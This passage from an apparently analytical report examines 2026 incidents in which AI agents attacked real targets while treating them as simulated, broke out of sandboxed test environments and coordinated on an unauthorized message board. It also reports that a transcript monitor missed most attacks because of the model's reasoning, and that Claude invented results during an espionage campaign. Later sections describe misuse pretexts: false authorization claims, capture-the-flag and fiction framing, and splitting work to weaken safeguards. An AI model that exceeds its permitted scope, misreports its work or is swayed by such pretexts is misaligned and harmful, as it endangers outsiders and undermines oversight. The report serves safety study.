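As in Anthropic's incidents, the test was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't explain all of the misconduct.

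AISI said in its first account that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood its actions were real. It later investigated this using simulated replications. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

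This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that the simulation was partly an excuse. A model that says real people would be harmed, and attacks anyway, has not simply misread the setting. Its behavior also resembles desensitization more closely than anything in Anthropic's experiments. However, a direct question can make a model consider something it would otherwise have overlooked, so the model may have been negligent rather than knowingly harmful when it attacked.

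Even if Mythos 5 acted knowingly, nobody has shown that exposure to simulated harm led it to do so. There is no earlier copy of the model with the same training minus the simulated attacks to compare it with.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, as long as testers don't treat that evidence as a measure of how often models misbehave in the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

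A model also doesn't have to think a situation is unreal to act harmfully in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. The agents had to break out of a sealed environment before they could attack, so they probably knew that the attack was outside the exercise. If so, they can't have joined in simply because they mistook Hugging Face for part of the test.

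### What the incidents mean for ordinary use

Most of the detailed evidence on the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a related document, but it is based only on that document, so it isn't an independent check on what happened.

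The incidents also cannot be used to estimate the risk to ordinary users, because the tests did not resemble everyday work such as asking an agent to update a spreadsheet. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total covers several models and tasks and includes many runs in which the model never reached the internet. AISI's figure for Mythos 5, about one in five, comes from one hard exercise with open internet access.

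The rerun experiments have a narrower version of the same problem, because researchers deliberately started them from points where a model was about to do something harmful. The results can show what would have changed the model's behavior at those points, but not how often a model reaches them. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most outputs, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than individual percentages.

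In ordinary deployment, users rarely tell an agent to hack anything, and released models have safeguards that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that its filters against cyberattacks would have stopped the three incidents it studied closely almost immediately, mainly because the prompts openly described an attack. An ordinary task that goes wrong wouldn't have such a prompt, but the filters also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript when they considered only the model's actions.

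Other safeguards were less reliable. A classifier that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the real targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

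The same recklessness appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models simulated software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Real work also includes many impossible tasks, broken tools and unclear permissions, though usually nobody has arranged them to provoke a failure.

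Anthropic considers behaviour like that in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use. However, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that the incidents had created.

Some remedies are simple. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable, monitor runs as they happen and state what is in scope. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be live, but a description would then be false and give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds online as simulated.

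## Fiction and false test claims in deployed products

In the 2026 test incidents, models concluded on their own that an attack was unreal or authorized. Users of released products can tell a model that a request is fiction or part of a test, and some do so falsely.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the networks of about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from exploring a network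 to attacking it.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but the operators were the ones playing a role, and they presented the attack as authorized, not as fictional. A model with a strong aversion to harm might still have agreed to help with a test it believed was authorized, much as Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real site because it assumed it had permission. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a false claim of permission can work, but not that Claude had been desensitized.

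It's also unclear how much the false claim contributed. The operators split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate and hid the wider purpose from the copies of Claude doing the work. Anthropic considers the false identity the key to the deception, but it had no comparison in which the operators split up the work without lying about who they were. Splitting up the work can make safeguards less effective by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards were less effective when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions.

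The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems despite the pretext. Claude also hindered the campaign by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

That November, Ars Technica reported that some outside security researchers doubted Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic said. Critics also objected that Anthropic's report contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could have used to check it. Their doubts were mostly about how much Claude did and how new the attack was, but outsiders also can't check how the pretext worked, because the conversations are not public.

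*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later account by Anthropic staff, reports that Claude ran commands and decided what to probe next, while a person directed the final download of stolen data. This is compatible with the 80 to 90% estimate, but both come from Anthropic.

### Pretexts in other misuse cases

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a case that comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Gemini declined when a user linked to China asked it to find weaknesses in a system that someone had already broken into, but it gave useful help after the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise. This looks like an effect of framing in real use, though the user may have changed other parts of the request too.

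Google reports that the same user kept using the pretext for several weeks. If one success had made Gemini permanently more likely to help, the user could have dropped it. The user's persistence is weak evidence that the pretext was still necessary, since people also repeat whatever worked last time. Google says it has since strengthened the model and its filters, but notes that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. Training Gemini to ignore claims to be a contestant would therefore inconvenience honest users, much as training models to ignore fictional frames does.

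In the clearest deployed case involving role-play, a Chinese company used Claude to power personas on more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude answered in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

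In most of those exchanges, Claude had no way to see that the other person was being deceived about what they were talking to, so it mistook a fraud for role-play that both sides understood. In a small number of sampled exchanges, its reasoning did recognize the harm, including when people disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but it still stayed in character. This resembles the finding that a model's internal signal for harm can persist during role-play while its signal for refusal weakens.

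Users exchanged about 2.36 million messages with the apps in those two weeks, an average of at most about 94 per person. So some conversations were probably long enough for erosion to matter, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude responded worse later in them. It also didn't test how Claude would have answered the same distressed people without a persona.

In other misuse cases, users linked to Chinese security agencies told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst or a public-opinion analyst for the government. In one related case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens to target. Anthropic doesn't attribute the reversal to role-play. People also give models job titles for ordinary reasons, so counting such instructions wouldn't show how often someone used them to get past a refusal.

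Many malicious users may not need a pretext. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests in the hacking cases it studied. Most of the activity consisted of requests that looked innocent, and people probably used the results to cause harm elsewhere.

### Long conversations with vulnerable users

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards.

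The statement matters because OpenAI can see far more real conversations than any outside researcher. But OpenAI didn't include failure rates in it or say whether fiction, distressing content or conversation length causes the problem. Experiments that measured safe replies turn by turn also had difficulty separating these causes.

On the day OpenAI published that statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information, and that he could get past some of its refusals by presenting his questions as research for a story. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, saying that Raine had violated its terms of use by circumventing safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

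If the allegation about the story is true, it describes a frame effect, whereas OpenAI's statement describes erosion. Both could have contributed over months of conversation, and we can't tell from one person's history how much each mattered.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a television character, and that it stayed in character when he needed help. The company argued that free speech law protected the chatbot's output, but in May 2025 a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so the question of whether role-play had weakened the chatbot's safeguards never went to trial.

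More suits against OpenAI followed in 2026. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued the company over a range of allegedly illegal conduct (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled. The same lawyers represent all eight states and the complaints share long passages, so they are not independent accounts of how ChatGPT behaves. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December 2026, the October complaints were less than two months old and contained allegations, not findings.

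### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since worked on its models' reliability in long conversations. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it built a test set of long conversations, based on real ones, that it expected models to fail. It estimates that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. These cases were unusually hard, so the result can't be used as a failure rate for ordinary long conversations.

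Even a low failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 out of every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and can use in later conversations. In internal tests across several conversations, changes including these notes improved safe responses by 52% in cases about harming others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, the improvements were 16% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement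 could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

Memory of earlier danger makes the model more careful, which is the opposite of what desensitization would predict. Labeling fiction correctly also matters here, because a summary that mistakes a character's despair for the user's own could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious with a novelist. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, but the company doesn't report how they handle fiction.

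### Why cases don't give rates

Developers' misuse reports describe pretexts case by case, and nobody appears to have published how often people use them or how often they work. Guru and colleagues come closest, with a count of 13,873 malicious actions by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. But they classified the hacking techniques, not the stories users told to get help with them. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so even a count of pretexts in this group wouldn't represent all misuse.

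Case reports make pretexts look more successful than they are, because a refused request usually ends without a victim or an investigation. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *d*₁ the chance that a company investigates a successful attempt, and *d*₀ the chance that it investigates a failed one. The share of investigated attempts that succeeded is then

*p**d*₁ / [*p**d*₁ + (1 − *p*)*d*₀].

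Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and the company investigates half of the successes but only 1% of the failures. About 51% of the attempts it investigates will be successes, roughly 25 times the true rate.

A company also may not know what happened after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users sometimes work with several companies' models. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic would see a working safeguard in its records even if the researcher got an answer elsewhere.

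Searching all role-play for disguised requests has the opposite problem, since most role-play is harmless. Suppose that one role-play conversation in 10,000 hides a harmful purpose, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct, so people would have to review a large sample to estimate how common disguised requests are.

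Changes in the models also make trends hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2026 cases cover nine months and several generations of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One researcher studying dangerous flu viruses ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked the work on stronger ones. If users move to whichever model helps them, a combined success rate won't describe any single model. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

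### What logged data could test

Where memory carries material between conversations, developers could check their records for desensitization. They would compare users who had earlier written violent fiction with users who had written nonviolent fiction, measuring how often the same version of a model complied with each group's plainly worded harmful requests in new conversations.

A difference between the two groups wouldn't be enough, because people who write violent stories may also word their later questions differently. Users without memory provide a check on this. Suppose compliance is 4 percentage points higher after violent fiction when memory is on, and 3 points higher when it is off. Stored memory can't explain the 3 points, so the estimate of its effect is

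4 − 3 = 1 percentage point.

This assumes that the people who turn memory on are otherwise similar to those who don't. A developer could avoid that assumption by switching memory on for a random group of users when it introduces the feature.

A more precise method would be to replay fixed requests with saved copies of users' memories, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their email agent. But people's stories and health disclosures are private, so this would need their consent or invented users.

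Researchers would also have to check whether the notes still contained the original pretext. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that saved standing instructions between sessions so that Claude could resume their work. If such instructions include the false claim that the targets have agreed to a security test, that claim still frames every later request, even when the latest message doesn't mention it. Someone reading only that message could mistake the claim's continuing effect for desensitization. Researchers could tell which it was by deleting only the false claim from the instructions.
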